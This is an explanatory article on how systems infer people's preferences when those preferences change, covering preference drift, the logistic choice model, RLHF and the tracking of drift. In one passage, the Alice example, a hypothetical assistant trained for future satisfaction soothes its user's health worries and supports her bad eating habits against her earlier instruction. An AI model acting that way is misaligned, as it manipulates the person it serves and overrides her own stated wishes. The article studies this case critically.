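# Estimating what a person truly prefers as their preferences change, and whether a system should help them change

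## What "true preference" and "drift" mean when a system learns from its user

Preference learning is the study of how to infer what people want from what they do and say. It underlies the recommender systems that pick songs, videos and products, and the chat assistants that keep notes on their users. Most of its methods assume that a person's wants stay the same, but they often change. People learn things, have children, tire of what they used to like, and sometimes come to like what a system keeps showing them. A system that serves someone for months therefore has to notice and respond to changes, including those it caused. Whether it does this well depends on what "preference" means, and the word has several meanings.

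### The loop, and the assumption of a fixed preference

An interactive learning system acts, observes the user's response, updates its model of the user and acts again. On a large social media platform, the action is a ranked list of posts. According to Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models, and LLM-Based Agents, Should Be Used to Enhance the ...*, the platform usually gathers candidate posts with a quick rule, scores each one with a heavier model, and then reorders the list for variety and similar constraints. The score is typically a weighted sum of predicted engagement (clicks, likes, viewing time), predicted survey answers and checks against the platform's policies. The platform logs the user's reactions and uses them in the next ranking. A chat assistant can run the same loop with sentences in place of clicks. Both systems gather reactions only to what they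 chose to show, so if a reader is never shown a long article, the system gets no evidence about whether that reader likes them.

Most methods assume that a person has a single fixed preference. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, point out that current techniques represent the person by one reward function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, and train the system to collect as much reward as possible. Assuming a fixed preference makes estimation easier, because every new observation bears on the same unknown quantity and errors average out as data accumulate. It also gives "the best behaviour" a definite meaning, because there is only one standard to judge it by. Once the reward function can change, two versions of the same person may rank the system's behaviour differently, and there may be no behaviour that is best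 by both rankings.

Developers who assume that preferences are fixed also choose, without noticing, which moment's preferences their system should satisfy. A recommender that learns from clicks scores each recommendation by the user's reaction at that moment. A developer who first learns a user's reward function and then trains a system on it scores everything by the user's initial preferences. The two methods have the same target if the user's preferences stay fixed, but their targets can conflict if those preferences change.

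### Revealed, stated and informed preferences

A revealed preference is a preference inferred from a person's choices. Someone who buys crisps every Friday and walks past the apples reveals a preference for crisps. Economists like the notion because anyone can observe a choice. But people choose only among the options they notice, and often in a hurry.

A stated preference is what a person says they prefer when asked. The same shopper may tell a survey that she would rather eat fruit. In *Recognising the importance of preference change*, Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022) note that people do not always answer honestly and that the wording of a question can sway them. They also report that the makers of recommenders have widely abandoned users' ratings because past behaviour predicted future behaviour better. That is a good reason only if the goal is to predict behaviour. However, Lazar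 and colleagues still find surveys among the signals that platforms use.

An informed preference is what a person would prefer with relevant information, reflection and self-control. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*, the economist John Harsanyi gives the example of Ron, who has pneumonia. Medicine A is the best treatment, but Ron asks for medicine B because he wrongly believes that B is the best. His actual preference is for B, but his informed preference is for A, since he would choose A if he knew the medical facts. Harsanyi defines informed preferences by information and its full use. Lazar and colleagues describe "considered" preferences, which also require a wider set of options and enough self-control. Their example is the many users who deplore the heated moral tone of online debate but keep clicking on posts that provoke outrage.

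An informed preference is still the person's own, and a doctor's or a platform's opinion of what would be good for the person does not replace it. Harsanyi gives the example of a drug addict who decides, after careful thought, that he would be better off without the drug, but seldom finds the willpower to resist it. If his wish to stop seems serious (he seeks medical help, say), Harsanyi accepts it as his informed preference. If the addict concludes after equally careful thought that he is better off continuing, Harsanyi accepts that too. Informed preferences are difficult for an interactive learning system to identify because they are hypothetical and no log contains them.

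People also have meta-preferences, or preferences about their own preferences. The standard example is the smoker who would prefer not to prefer smoking, which appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on preferences. Franklin and colleagues add that people care how their preferences come about. Someone might welcome a love of opera that grew out of lessons but resent it if hidden messages had produced it.

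"True preference" means whichever of these a system ought to serve. Harsanyi counts informed preferences as true, except for a few he regards as spurious, such as a neurotic's compulsion to wash his hands or a taste someone affects because it is fashionable. Franklin and colleagues object to any such definition because people may not value calm reflection and full information, and some feel that their real preferences come out in the more emotional parts of their lives. A definition that requires reflection therefore already favors some of a person's meta-preferences over others. Philosophers dispute whether a single true preference exists.

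### A reader who stops choosing the long article

Suppose a reading app repeatedly offers a reader a choice between a long article and a short clip on the same subject. Over the first 100 offers, he picks the article 80 times. Some months later, over another 100 offers, he picks the article 40 times.

Chance alone hardly explains the drop. If his rate of choosing articles had not changed, the best estimate of it would come from pooling all 200 choices, of which 120, or 60%, were articles. The difference between two samples of 100 would have a standard error of √(0.6 × 0.4 × (1/100 + 1/100)), or about 0.069. The actual difference is 0.40, or 5.8 standard errors, and chance would produce a gap that large, in either direction, roughly 8 times in a billion. Even if a company searched through a million readers whose rates had not changed, it would have less than a 1% chance of finding one with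 such a gap.

This calculation treats the 200 choices as independent, but real choices come in runs. If the reader always chose in blocks of ten, such as ten articles one evening and ten clips another, each period would contain only ten independent choices. The same formula would then give a gap of 1.8 standard errors, which chance produces about 7 times in 100. The conclusion that something changed therefore depends on the choices being spread out, and the rest of the case assumes they were. A system that assumed his preference was fixed would estimate it at 60%, which doesn't match his preference in either period.

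So something changed, but not necessarily his preference. Preference drift is change over time in the preference that generates a person's behaviour, as opposed to noise or a change of context. The drop still has at least five possible explanations.

His context may be new. Perhaps he now reads on a crowded bus and would still choose the article at a desk. Engineers easily mistake this for drift. *SIFT* (Dabriwal, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for example, compared the search filters that Airbnb guests used in two separate twelve-month periods, matched by season. For 60–65% of guests, the most-used filter differed between the periods, and on average 2.65 of a guest's top five filters stayed the same. The paper describes this as drift in preference, but its examples include guests whose minimum number of bedrooms rose, which it attributes to a growing travel party, and a guest whose most-used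 filter became "crib" after a year of never using it. A new baby probably explains the crib filter better than a change in taste does. Some of the difference may also be noise, since a person who searches only a few times a year can easily end up with a different top filter.

Weaker self-control could produce the same numbers. The reader may pick clips late at night, when he is tired, and regret it in the morning. In that case his informed preference has not changed, but his behaviour has moved away from it. The distinction between preference and behaviour is less firm than it sounds, though. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that feeding behaviour varies with blood sugar and sexual behaviour with hormones, and describes it as plausible to count such states as "visceral preferences". On that view, the tired reader really does prefer the clip for as long as he is tired.

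He may have learned, for example, that the clips come from the same reporters and contain the same facts. That would change his preference between article and clip but not what he wants from reading, which is to be well informed without losing an hour. The encyclopedia's example is a shopper who prefers fluoride toothpaste because she believes that fluoride prevents cavities. If she stops believing that, she may also lose the preference.

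Alternatively, his taste may have changed, so that he enjoys long articles less without having learned anything new about them. George Stigler and Gary Becker argued in 1977 that economists need not explain behaviour this way, because stable underlying preferences, together with changes in information, prices and income, could account even for addiction, fashion and the effects of advertising. Economists largely dropped the subject of preference change afterwards. But according to the encyclopedia, the formal models in which beliefs drive every change work only under fairly strong constraints, so they may be unable to represent some changes. Most people can also remember liking things as children that no longer appeal to them.

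The fifth candidate is the app itself. An induced preference shift is a change in preference caused by the system's own actions. Franklin and colleagues explain that preferences shape behaviour, but behaviour also creates preferences. An app that gets a reader to watch more clips may therefore make him like clips more, which leads it to offer more of them. It is less clear how strong this effect is in practice. Lazar and colleagues, severe critics of recommenders, concede that rigorous evidence that recommenders cause the problems of online debate is mixed.

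The app's influence can also work through any of the other explanations. Playing clips automatically changes the reader's context, sending them at midnight tests his self-control, and labeling them well teaches him something. Finding that his taste changed therefore doesn't show who or what changed it. The counts of 80 and 40 fit all these explanations equally well, so separating them takes other evidence, such as people's own accounts of why they changed. For *HorizonBench* (2026), a test of how assistants handle changing preferences, 160 people rated their preferences over 13 weeks, before and after planned life events, and wrote down why those preferences had changed.

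### Alice and her assistant

Carroll and colleagues introduce the ethical problem with an example. Alice, who has health problems, asks her AI assistant to help her become healthier and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.

Alice's original instruction expressed a meta-preference. She expected to want fast food and asked for help resisting it, so her later request is what she predicted, and that is a reason to refuse it. But she may have had good news from her doctor, or decided that she was giving up too much pleasure for too little health. If so, an assistant that refuses her request is holding an adult to a rule she has dropped.

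In the second version of the case, the assistant helps cause the change. Its developers trained it to maximise Alice's future satisfaction, and in training it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfied her more than constantly encouraging her to eat well. So it ignores her original wish and even supports her bad eating habits. Alice ends up truly satisfied and endorses what the assistant did, but the Alice who gave the first instruction might have been horrified and called it manipulation.

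Harsanyi's test helps with only part of this. If the assistant soothed Alice with false reassurance, her contentment rests on a factual error, and her informed preference may still be for healthy food. But if it told her nothing false and only dulled her worry, she may know all the relevant facts and care about them less, in which case more information would not bring back her old preference.

The cases of Alice and the reader raise the same three questions. What does the person prefer? Has that preference changed, and if so, why? And what may the system do about it? It could follow the new preference, keep to the old one, or help the person towards one of them. Knowing why a preference changed doesn't settle what the system may do. Even if engineers proved that their own ranking had shifted the reader's taste to clips, they would still have to decide what to show him tomorrow.

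When a system is unsure what a user prefers, people seem to want it to ask. In *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, Dey, Das and colleagues (2026) had annotators in five languages choose between an assistant's possible replies in 500 dialogues. Where the user had stated a preference and nothing contradicted it, annotators picked the reply that acted on it 90.4% of the time. That share fell to 8.5% where the evidence had become ambiguous, as when a user who likes savoury food mentions exploring the local bakeries. Most annotators then favoured a reply that checked whether the old preference still held, asked for missing information, or offered options without committing to either. Once the user had said she had come to enjoy something sweet, only 6.2% wanted the assistant to keep acting on the old preference.

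The annotators judged dialogues written for the study and had no stake in the outcome, and the assistant had not caused the changes they saw. Asking Alice would help somewhat in the first version of her case, where she could explain what had happened since her original instruction. In the second version, she would sincerely answer that she is happy as she is, partly because the assistant had soothed her.

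## How a preference is inferred from behaviour, and what behaviour cannot show

A system can infer what a person wants from their choices only if it assumes something about how wants produce choices. Most systems assume that people usually choose what they prefer, and do so more reliably when the preference is strong.

### From choices to utilities

The Bradley-Terry model, also known as the logistic choice model, makes this assumption exact. Let u_A stand for how much the reader in the reading app wants the long article and u_C for how much he wants the short clip. These numbers are called utilities. The probability that he picks the article is

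P(article) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(u_A − u_C)))

where β measures how consistently he chooses. If β is zero, he picks at random whatever his utilities are. As β grows, he picks the option with the higher utility almost every time. The same formula can be turned round to give the utilities from the choices:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = β(u_A − u_C)

The reader picked the article in 80 of his first 100 choices, so the left side is ln(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. The gap between the two utilities is 1.39 if his consistency is 1, but 0.69 if it is 2. Someone who mildly prefers articles and chooses carefully therefore produces the same record as someone who strongly prefers them and chooses carelessly. With 100 choices, the 95% confidence interval for the product of gap and consistency runs from about 0.90 to 1.88. More choices would narrow that interval, but they could never separate the gap from the consistency.

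For many purposes this doesn't matter. Suppose the app also offers podcasts, and the reader picks clips over podcasts 60% of the time. His odds are 4 to 1 for articles over clips and 3 to 2 for clips over podcasts. In this model odds multiply, so he should pick articles over podcasts at 6 to 1, or about 86% of the time, and the app can check whether he does. The ranking of the three formats, which is all the app needs to decide what to show next, is the same at any level of consistency, and so is the ratio of the gaps between them.

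The ambiguity is a problem when a system compares the same person at two times. If the reader's share of articles had fallen from 80% to 60%, the product would have fallen from 1.39 to 0.41. That could mean that his preference for articles had shrunk by 71%, or that he liked them as much as ever but was distracted and chose 71% less consistently. His share actually fell to 40%, which is harder to explain by distraction, because distraction pulls choices towards 50% but not past it. If the model is right, he now prefers the clip. But the evidence for that is weaker than the evidence that something changed, since a person choosing at random would pick 40 or fewer articles out of 100 about 3% of the time. Models that let utilities vary over time have the same ambiguity.

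Developers usually fit the model to thousands of choices at once. They search for the utilities that make the recorded choices most probable, which is the same as minimising the sum of −ln(P) over those choices, where P is the probability the model gave each one. A choice given a probability of 80% adds 0.22 to the sum, and one given 20% adds 1.61. Developers of chat assistants do this too, in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare two outputs, the developers fit a reward function to the comparisons, and they train the assistant to score well on it. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, point out that multiplying the whole reward function by a positive number has the same effect on the predicted choices as changing how consistently people are assumed to choose.

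Recommenders must cover millions of items, most of which a given user has never seen. Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, describe a common design that represents each user and each item as a list of numbers and scores the match between them, for example by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results. They also describe an idealised recommender in which the scores equal the utility users actually get and users' preferences never change, but they say neither assumption holds in practice.

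### Many wants fit the same behaviour

The logistic model treats mistakes as random, but people also make the same mistakes repeatedly. In an experiment on anchoring, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. A system that uses the logistic model will count a repeated mistake as a preference. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that a system cannot learn both a person's mistakes and their wants from behaviour alone.

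Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward function into behaviour. The planner therefore contains all of the person's good sense and biases. The observer sees only the resulting behaviour. They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so collecting more data cannot help.

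Even then, every reward function fits. For any reward function at all, there is a planner that turns it into the observed behaviour, if only because a planner could ignore its input and always produce that behaviour. Suppose that the reader always picks articles in the morning and clips at midnight. A sensible account is that he wants to be well informed but gives in when he is tired. Three odd accounts fit equally well:

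- He wants nothing, and his planner produces this behaviour regardless.
- He wants exactly what he does, articles in the morning and clips at midnight, and he pursues it perfectly.
- He wants the opposite of what he does, and he always picks the worst option by his own standards.

An app built on the account that he wants exactly what he does would show him clips at midnight, as an app that relies on clicks does, while one built on the account that he wants the opposite would hide them. Armstrong and Mindermann use an earlier theorem by Everitt and colleagues to show that, whatever the system does, its loss is at least half the worst possible loss under some reward function that fits the behaviour.

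When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this does not work for inferring preferences from behaviour. They measure the simplicity of an account by its Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that writes it out. Applying an account's planner to its reward function produces the behaviour, and this takes only one short instruction, so no account can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour. But each of the three odd accounts needs only a few lines more than that description, so all three are about as short as any account can be. Choosing the simplest account does not even distinguish a person's wants from their opposites, because reversing both the reward function and the planner leaves the behaviour unchanged and adds almost nothing to the program.

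They also conjecture that the sensible account is longer than the odd ones. Their main reason is that a sensible account must give the exact size of every bias and explain, for example, why anchoring seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. It must also settle what counts as rational, and people disagree about that and change their minds. Even if the sensible account were as short as the odd ones, simplicity would give no strong reason to choose it over them.

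A more serious limitation is that the length of a program depends on the computer language. Someone could invent a language in which the sensible account takes a single character, although they would be building the answer into the language. The result therefore covers only "reasonable" languages, in which steps like reversing a reward function are short to write, and researchers haven't agreed on what makes a language reasonable.

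People judge what others want all the time, and their judgements often agree, so the theorem doesn't show that preferences are unknowable. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and did not come from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because the assumptions concern which wants are likely and what counts as roughly rational.

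### What the added assumptions cost

The logistic model already makes the normative assumption that people err only at random. This assumption is easy to use and lets a system learn from fairly few choices, but the system then can't distinguish a habit the person regrets from a preference.

Researchers can instead write particular biases into the model. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015), by Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman, describes models that infer a person's preferences together with features of their decision-making, such as short-sighted planning. In the paper's experiments, human subjects inferred other people's preferences from their choices, and did not simply assume that people most valued what they chose most often. The more realistic models supported more accurate inferences, but the paper judged accuracy by how well the models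 matched human inferences, and its conclusion lists finding another standard as a priority. Such models can also correct only the biases that their designers included.

A system could also study how a person errs on tasks where it already knows what they want, such as a game with a score, and apply what it learns elsewhere. That assumes the person makes the same sort of errors with money or news as in the game. Another approach is to treat biases as sensible shortcuts for a mind with limited time and memory. Armstrong and Mindermann object that this is extremely hard to do and assumes people's goals are roughly those of evolution, which they are not.

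A system could instead ask people which of their choices were mistakes. Their answers are useful evidence, but a system that relies on them has to assume they are accurate. People have blind spots about their own biases, and even the order of the questions can change how they describe their values.

Finally, an observer might look at how a person reaches a decision. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a poker player who calls a bet with a strong hand. She may want to win money and expect her cards to win. Or she may be attracted to her opponent, take his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand, and want to flatter him by losing. Calling fits both explanations, but the steps of her reasoning would distinguish them. An observer could read such steps in a computer program if its variables mean what their names suggest, but to read them in a brain, the observer would first have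 to work out what its activity represents.

In the reader's case, it would be enough to assume that his morning choices count for more than his midnight ones. That assumption may well be right, but it is a judgement about him that his reading history doesn't contain.

### When impulse and reflection share control

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare a platform to a party host who sees that a guest has emptied a bowl of crisps. The guest may want more, or may hope the host will move the bowl out of reach. In their model, an impulsive "system 1" and a reflective "system 2" share control of each user. They explicitly judge that the preferences of system 2 are the user's actual preferences, and work out the consequences. Other writers doubt that anyone has such a rational agent inside them.

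A user in the model scrolls through a stream of items. While system 2 is interested, each item gives the user an average value of v but takes time that would have been worth W elsewhere, so the net gain is v − W. After each item, system 2 stays interested with probability q. Once it loses interest, further items are worth nothing to the user, and each still takes time worth W. But the user may not be able to leave, because with probability p an item appeals to system 1 and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the "moreishness" of the content.

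A visit therefore has two phases. The phase in which system 2 is interested lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average, and the phase in which impulse alone keeps the user there lasts p/(1 − p) items on average. This gives

expected length of a visit = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility of a visit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

System 2 decides whether to open the app at all, and it stays away if the expected utility is negative.

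Suppose that v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that the user wants five items on average. As the platform makes its content more moreish and changes nothing else, the formulas give these results:

| Moreishness (p) | Expected items per visit | Expected utility per visit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 10 | 0 |
| above 5/6 | 0 (the user stays away) | 0 |

As content becomes more moreish, visits get longer while the user gets less out of them. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that this holds generally when only moreishness varies, and that visits are longest when the user's utility is exactly zero. If moreishness increases further, the user quits altogether, so the platform would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse without warning.

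Longer visits can also mean that users are better off. If p is 0 and the platform makes its content interesting for longer, so that q rises to 8/9, the average visit is again nine items long, but its utility is now 9 instead of 1. The platform cannot distinguish these two cases by visit length, and neither could a well-meaning outsider with the same data, such as the maker of a browser plug-in that reorders the feed. Even a platform run solely for its users' welfare would therefore make the same mistake if it measured welfare by engagement.

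Moreish content is not always bad, since people may also enjoy what grabs their attention. Suppose that in the same example, the average value of an item rises with moreishness, so that v = 2 + 0.8p. As p goes from 0 to 0.5, utility rises from 5 to 6 and visits lengthen from five items to six. Beyond that, visits keep getting longer but utility falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.9, when a visit lasts more than 13 items. Engagement is therefore a good guide to welfare up to a point, but the length of visits doesn't show where that point is.

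The model is theoretical and simplified. It assumes that users correctly predict what a visit will be worth to them and that using the platform never changes their tastes. Even with fixed preferences, engagement in the model misleads the platform about what users prefer. The model also suggests that the decision to open the app is better evidence of preference than time spent scrolling, because system 2 makes that decision. If someone avoids the app for weeks and then scrolls for two hours, their absence is also evidence of what they prefer.

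### People who are still learning what they like

So far, the person has known what they like, even if they haven't always acted on it. But someone who has never tried a podcast can't know how much they would enjoy one. Their choices will change as they find out, even if the enjoyment each option would give them stays the same. A system that uses only choices could easily mistake this learning for preference drift.

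*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies how to help such a person. A multi-armed bandit is a row of slot machines that pay out at different, unknown rates, and pulling an arm means playing one. In the assistive version, the person suggests an arm, and a robot then pulls either that arm or another. The person sees the payoff but the robot doesn't, just as an app cannot observe whether its user enjoyed an article. The aim is to keep regret low, meaning the total payoff lost compared with always pulling the best arm.

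If a person knows what they like and only slips occasionally, the robot can pull whichever arm they have suggested most often, and the expected regret will stay below a fixed limit however long they play. But Chan and colleagues prove that the same rule can fail permanently if the person is still learning. For example, a listener might have one bad experience with podcasts and go back to asking for articles. The robot counts those requests as evidence that she prefers articles and supplies more of them, so she never hears the podcast that would have changed her mind.

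The robot can prevent this by pulling every arm occasionally, at a rate that falls over time, and otherwise following the person's most frequent suggestion. If the person suggests the arm with the best record to date more often than any other, the team will eventually pull the best arm almost all the time. But the robot has to override some of the person's suggestions to achieve this.

A person who learns well on their own is not necessarily a better partner for the robot. Suppose that payoffs are either 1 or 0, and that the person suggests the same arm again after a 1 and a different arm after a 0. This "win-stay-lose-shift" strategy does poorly in isolation, because the person abandons even the best arm whenever it yields a 0. But the robot can infer the last payoff exactly from each suggestion, so it can keep count and play as well as if it had seen the payoffs itself. A more sophisticated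 learner, who weighs all their past experience or chooses partly at random, reveals less with each suggestion.

Chan and colleagues simulated people choosing among four arms over 50 rounds. With a robot's help, win-stay-lose-shift had an average regret of 3.5, close to the 3.2 of the best strategy without help. The robot lowered regret by 3.75 points for win-stay-lose-shift but by only 0.60 for Thompson sampling, a strategy that learns well in the long run but chooses partly at random. Across 12 strategies, the more a person's early suggestions revealed about the best arm, the lower the team's regret, with a correlation of −0.82.

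When a robot wrongly assumed that the person already knew their own tastes, the two together did worse than the person would have done alone for four of the five kinds of learner. A wrong assumption about how the person learns was sometimes less harmful. A robot trained to help one simple kind of learner, who picks the best option so far 90% of the time and otherwise picks at random, also helped the other three kinds that had room to improve. These learners were all simple computer programs, though, and nobody knows how closely real people resemble them.

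Giles and Chan (2020), in *Accounting for Human Learning when Inferring Human Preferences*, found that an observer who doesn't intervene can infer more about the preferences of someone who is still learning than of someone who already knows what to do. In their example, one button usually delivers an apple and the other usually delivers a banana, but the machine sometimes swaps them. When swaps are frequent, a person who knows the machine has little reason to favour either button, so their choices reveal little about which fruit they prefer. If the machine swaps half the time, their choices reveal nothing. A newcomer learns from what they get, so if they press a button, receive a banana and press it again, they probably like bananas. This holds however often the machine swaps.

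Giles and Chan then simulated people moving around a grid with 25 possible reward functions, so a random guess would be right 4% of the time. Learners were more informative than experts when both made many random errors, but less informative when errors were rare. After 181 demonstrations, an observer that mistook a learner for an expert, or an expert for a learner, gave the true reward function a probability only slightly above 4%. An observer that knew the person was learning, and was wrong only about one detail of how they learned, often gave it 20% or more.

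The observer's worst errors came from the earliest demonstrations, which supports the common practice of letting people try a task before researchers record their choices. It also suggests that app designers should be cautious about inferring preferences from what someone does in their first week with a new feature.

These results depend on the learning rules the researchers chose. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) replace particular rules with broad conditions. They consider learners whose average shortfall against the best fixed choice shrinks to zero, and learners whose behaviour settles into the pattern of the logistic model. For each kind of learner, they prove guarantees for some methods of inference and show that no guarantee is possible for others.

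### Preferences that form during a conversation

A person can also lack a preference because they don't know there is anything to prefer. A first-time hiker, for example, can't give a useful answer when asked how deep the treads on her boots should be. Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin (2026), in *Beyond expert users*, argue that an assistant must first help such a user form a preference.

The CoPref model divides the features of a product into three groups, following an old distinction in economics. People can state a preference about "search" features, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need to see examples before they know what they like in "experience" features, such as the cut of a neckline. They need an explanation before they can judge "credence" features, such as the difference between two technical fabrics. The same feature can belong to different groups for different people,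 since some shoppers already know about fabrics.

Saracay and colleagues asked 25 people to imagine shopping for a sweater and questioned them about ten of its features. For each feature, participants could state a preference, ask for examples or ask for an explanation. Nobody could answer all ten questions without help. Participants went on to state a preference 85% of the time after asking for examples and 75% of the time after asking for an explanation.

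Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a test for assistants. An assistant talks for up to five turns with a simulated shopper, searches a catalogue of clothes, films or books, and recommends five items. The shopper picks one, knowing only about the features that have come up so far. The assistant succeeds if the shopper picks the target, an item that a real customer bought or rated highly.

claude-sonnet-4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it received the shopper's full preferences in advance, but the pair succeeded only 27.6% of the time when it had to talk to the shopper. None of the five models tested exceeded 56% in any category. Lack of information was only part of the cause. gpt-5.2 succeeded 57% of the time with shoppers who could answer any question, but 27.7% of the time with shoppers who sometimes needed examples or explanations. The assistants asked plenty of questions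 and showed examples, but did not volunteer explanations of technical features. About a fifth of gpt-5.2's questions asked shoppers to confirm something they had already said clearly.

The smaller gpt-4.1-mini did better than gpt-5.2 overall, with an average success rate of 36%. It used all five turns, while gpt-5.2 often ended the conversation early to search. When the researchers gave shoppers complete lists of the items' features instead of gpt-4.1-mini's descriptions, its success rate rose to 46%, although a real shopper might not read such a long list. Giving the model the shopper's past purchases did not help.

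The simulated shoppers are crude in some ways. Saracay and colleagues used the real customer's purchases to infer which features a simulated shopper understood, and this method made the name of a book's author a credence feature for every reader in the test. A language model also identified which features the assistant's questions referred to, and was right only 74% of the time.

A deeper limitation of CoPref as an account of how preferences form is that each shopper has a target from the beginning, which fixes what the shopper will prefer once a feature comes up. The assistant can decide when a preference appears but not what it will be. In practice, an assistant that describes one fabric as breathable and another as cheap may produce a preference that a different description would have reversed. In the sweater study, a preference counted as formed once the participant wrote one down, so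 the study can't show whether another explanation would have led to a different one.

*AcCoRD* (2026), a related test, complicates its simulated shoppers' behaviour in other ways. Some insist on a nonexistent product until the assistant has looked for it and failed to find it, and some would accept a substitute but be less satisfied with it. Others prefer niche options that they would be unlikely to think of unprompted. But these shoppers, too, follow preferences that the designers wrote.

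### How the way of asking changes the answer

Even people who know exactly what they want can express it in different ways. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues studied this with a game in which a vehicle loses a point for each move, gains a point for each coin and gains 50 points for reaching a goal. They taught participants these rules, showed them pairs of short routes and asked which they preferred. The experimenters set the rules, so they knew what the participants were supposed to want.

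People who agree on the rules can still judge a route either by the points scored so far or by the quality of the decisions. Suppose the goal is six moves away. One route spends its first three moves going in the wrong direction to collect two coins, and another spends them heading for the goal. After three moves, the detour has scored −1 and the direct route −3, so anyone who judges by points should prefer the detour. But a driver who plays perfectly from then on will finish with 40 points after the detour and 44 after the direct route, so anyone who judges by decisions should prefer the direct route. With a consistency of 1, the logistic model gives a probability of 88% that people will choose the detour if they judge by points, and 2% if they judge by decisions. A system that assumes the wrong method will learn the wrong reward function, even from honest answers.

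Most RLHF research assumes that people judge behaviour by points scored, but without prompting, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' participants were closer to judging it by the quality of the decisions. The researchers tried to change how people answered rather than change the model to fit them. In one experiment, with about 40 people in each condition, they displayed either the points or a measure of decision quality next to each route, without telling participants to use it. Each display shifted answers towards the matching way of judging. The reward functions learned from those answers also led to near-optimal play more often, for nearly every amount of data.

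Real systems can't display such numbers, because calculating them requires knowing what the person wants. So in another experiment, the researchers taught participants one of the two methods, with ten people in each condition. Again, both groups' answers moved towards the method they had learned. Training people to judge by decisions produced a better reward function, but training them to judge by points gave comparatively poor results, even when the system assumed that method.

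The training also carried over poorly to a new game with different rules. People trained to judge by points still did so more than an untrained group, but people trained to judge by decisions showed no significant shift. The researchers suspect that working out decision quality in an unfamiliar game was tiring, and that group reported more trouble concentrating. But the untrained group already judged largely by decisions, which left less room for training to make a difference. Changing only the wording of the question had weaker effects, which were significant for some methods and settings but not others.

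These experiments were all meant to change how people expressed a preference without changing the preference itself. The researchers could be fairly confident that the preference hadn't changed, because the participants' goal was set by the rules of a game and stayed the same in every condition. This would be much harder to establish with someone's own tastes. If a reading app teaches its users to rate articles by how much they learned rather than how much they enjoyed them, it may only get clearer answers about what they already valued. But it may also lead them to care more about learning, and their ratings would look the same either way.

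## How a changing preference is tracked and a change detected

The basic logistic model gives each option a fixed utility. To track a changing preference, a system must also assume something about how the preference changes, and the right assumption depends on the kind of drift.

### Abrupt, gradual and recurring drift

Abrupt drift happens between one choice and the next. The reading app's user might learn that the clips contain the same facts as the long articles, and choose differently from then on. Gradual drift happens over many choices, as when he tires of long articles. In recurring drift, an earlier preference comes back, such as a taste for ghost stories every October.

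In *Rank aggregation for non-stationary data streams*, Irurozki, Perez and colleagues (2021) note that a "gradual" change can mean either a slow one or a small one. They study groups of people who rank a set of options. In their model, the group's consensus ranking changes suddenly but only slightly, for example when two neighbouring options swap places. Such a change is hard to detect, whereas a large, slow change is easy to detect but hard to date.

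Recurring drift can look like a series of new changes. If the reader picks articles every morning and clips every midnight, a system that doesn't account for the time of day will detect two changes a day and each time relearn a preference it had already learned. It would do better to keep separate estimates for morning and night, or to store old estimates and reuse them.

### Preferences that wander and preferences that jump

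Let g be the gap between the reader's utilities for the article and the clip, with his consistency set to 1. In one family of models, the gap wanders a little at each step:

g_t = g_(t−1) + w_t

P(article at time t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g_t))

Here w_t is a random step with mean zero and variance q. The second line is the logistic model with a time index, which statisticians call a dynamic Bradley-Terry model.

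The standard tool for tracking a wandering quantity is the Kalman filter. It is easiest to follow if the reader gives a numerical rating of how much he preferred the article, so that each rating equals g plus noise with a variance of r. The filter keeps an estimate of g and a variance p that measures how uncertain the estimate is. At each step, it first raises the uncertainty from p to p + q, because the preference may have moved since the last rating. It then uses the new rating:

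k = (p + q) / (p + q + r)

new estimate = old estimate + k × (rating − old estimate)

new uncertainty = (1 − k) × (p + q)

The gain, k, is the fraction of the difference between the actual and expected rating that the filter adds to its estimate of the preference. If r is 1 and q is 0.01, the gain settles at about 0.095, so a rating one point higher than expected raises the estimate by about a tenth of a point. If q is 0.09 instead, the gain settles at about 0.26. If q is zero, the gain shrinks towards zero as ratings accumulate, and the estimate approaches a plain average. The value at which the gain settles therefore depends on the ratio of q to r, which is an assumption about how much the preference changes between ratings compared with how noisy the ratings are. Because choices are yes-or-no answers rather than ratings, systems that learn from them use approximate versions of the same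 update.

A recommender can track a user's changing preferences as changes in the list of numbers that represents the user. In *Temporal Matrix Factorization for Tracking Concept Drift in Individual User Preferences*, Lo, Liao and Chang (2015) objected that earlier Kalman-filter recommenders either gave these changes no direction or assumed that every user's preferences changed by the same rule. They instead estimated each user's list at successive times, fitted a separate linear rule to each user's changes, and used it to predict that user's next list. Compared with a model that ignored time, this reduced the error in predicted ratings by roughly 20% on simulated data and 5% on ratings from Ciao, a product review site. Most of the improvement came from users whose lists had been changing. But the method assumes that items never change, so if a magazine's articles got worse, it would record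 this as a change in the readers' preferences.

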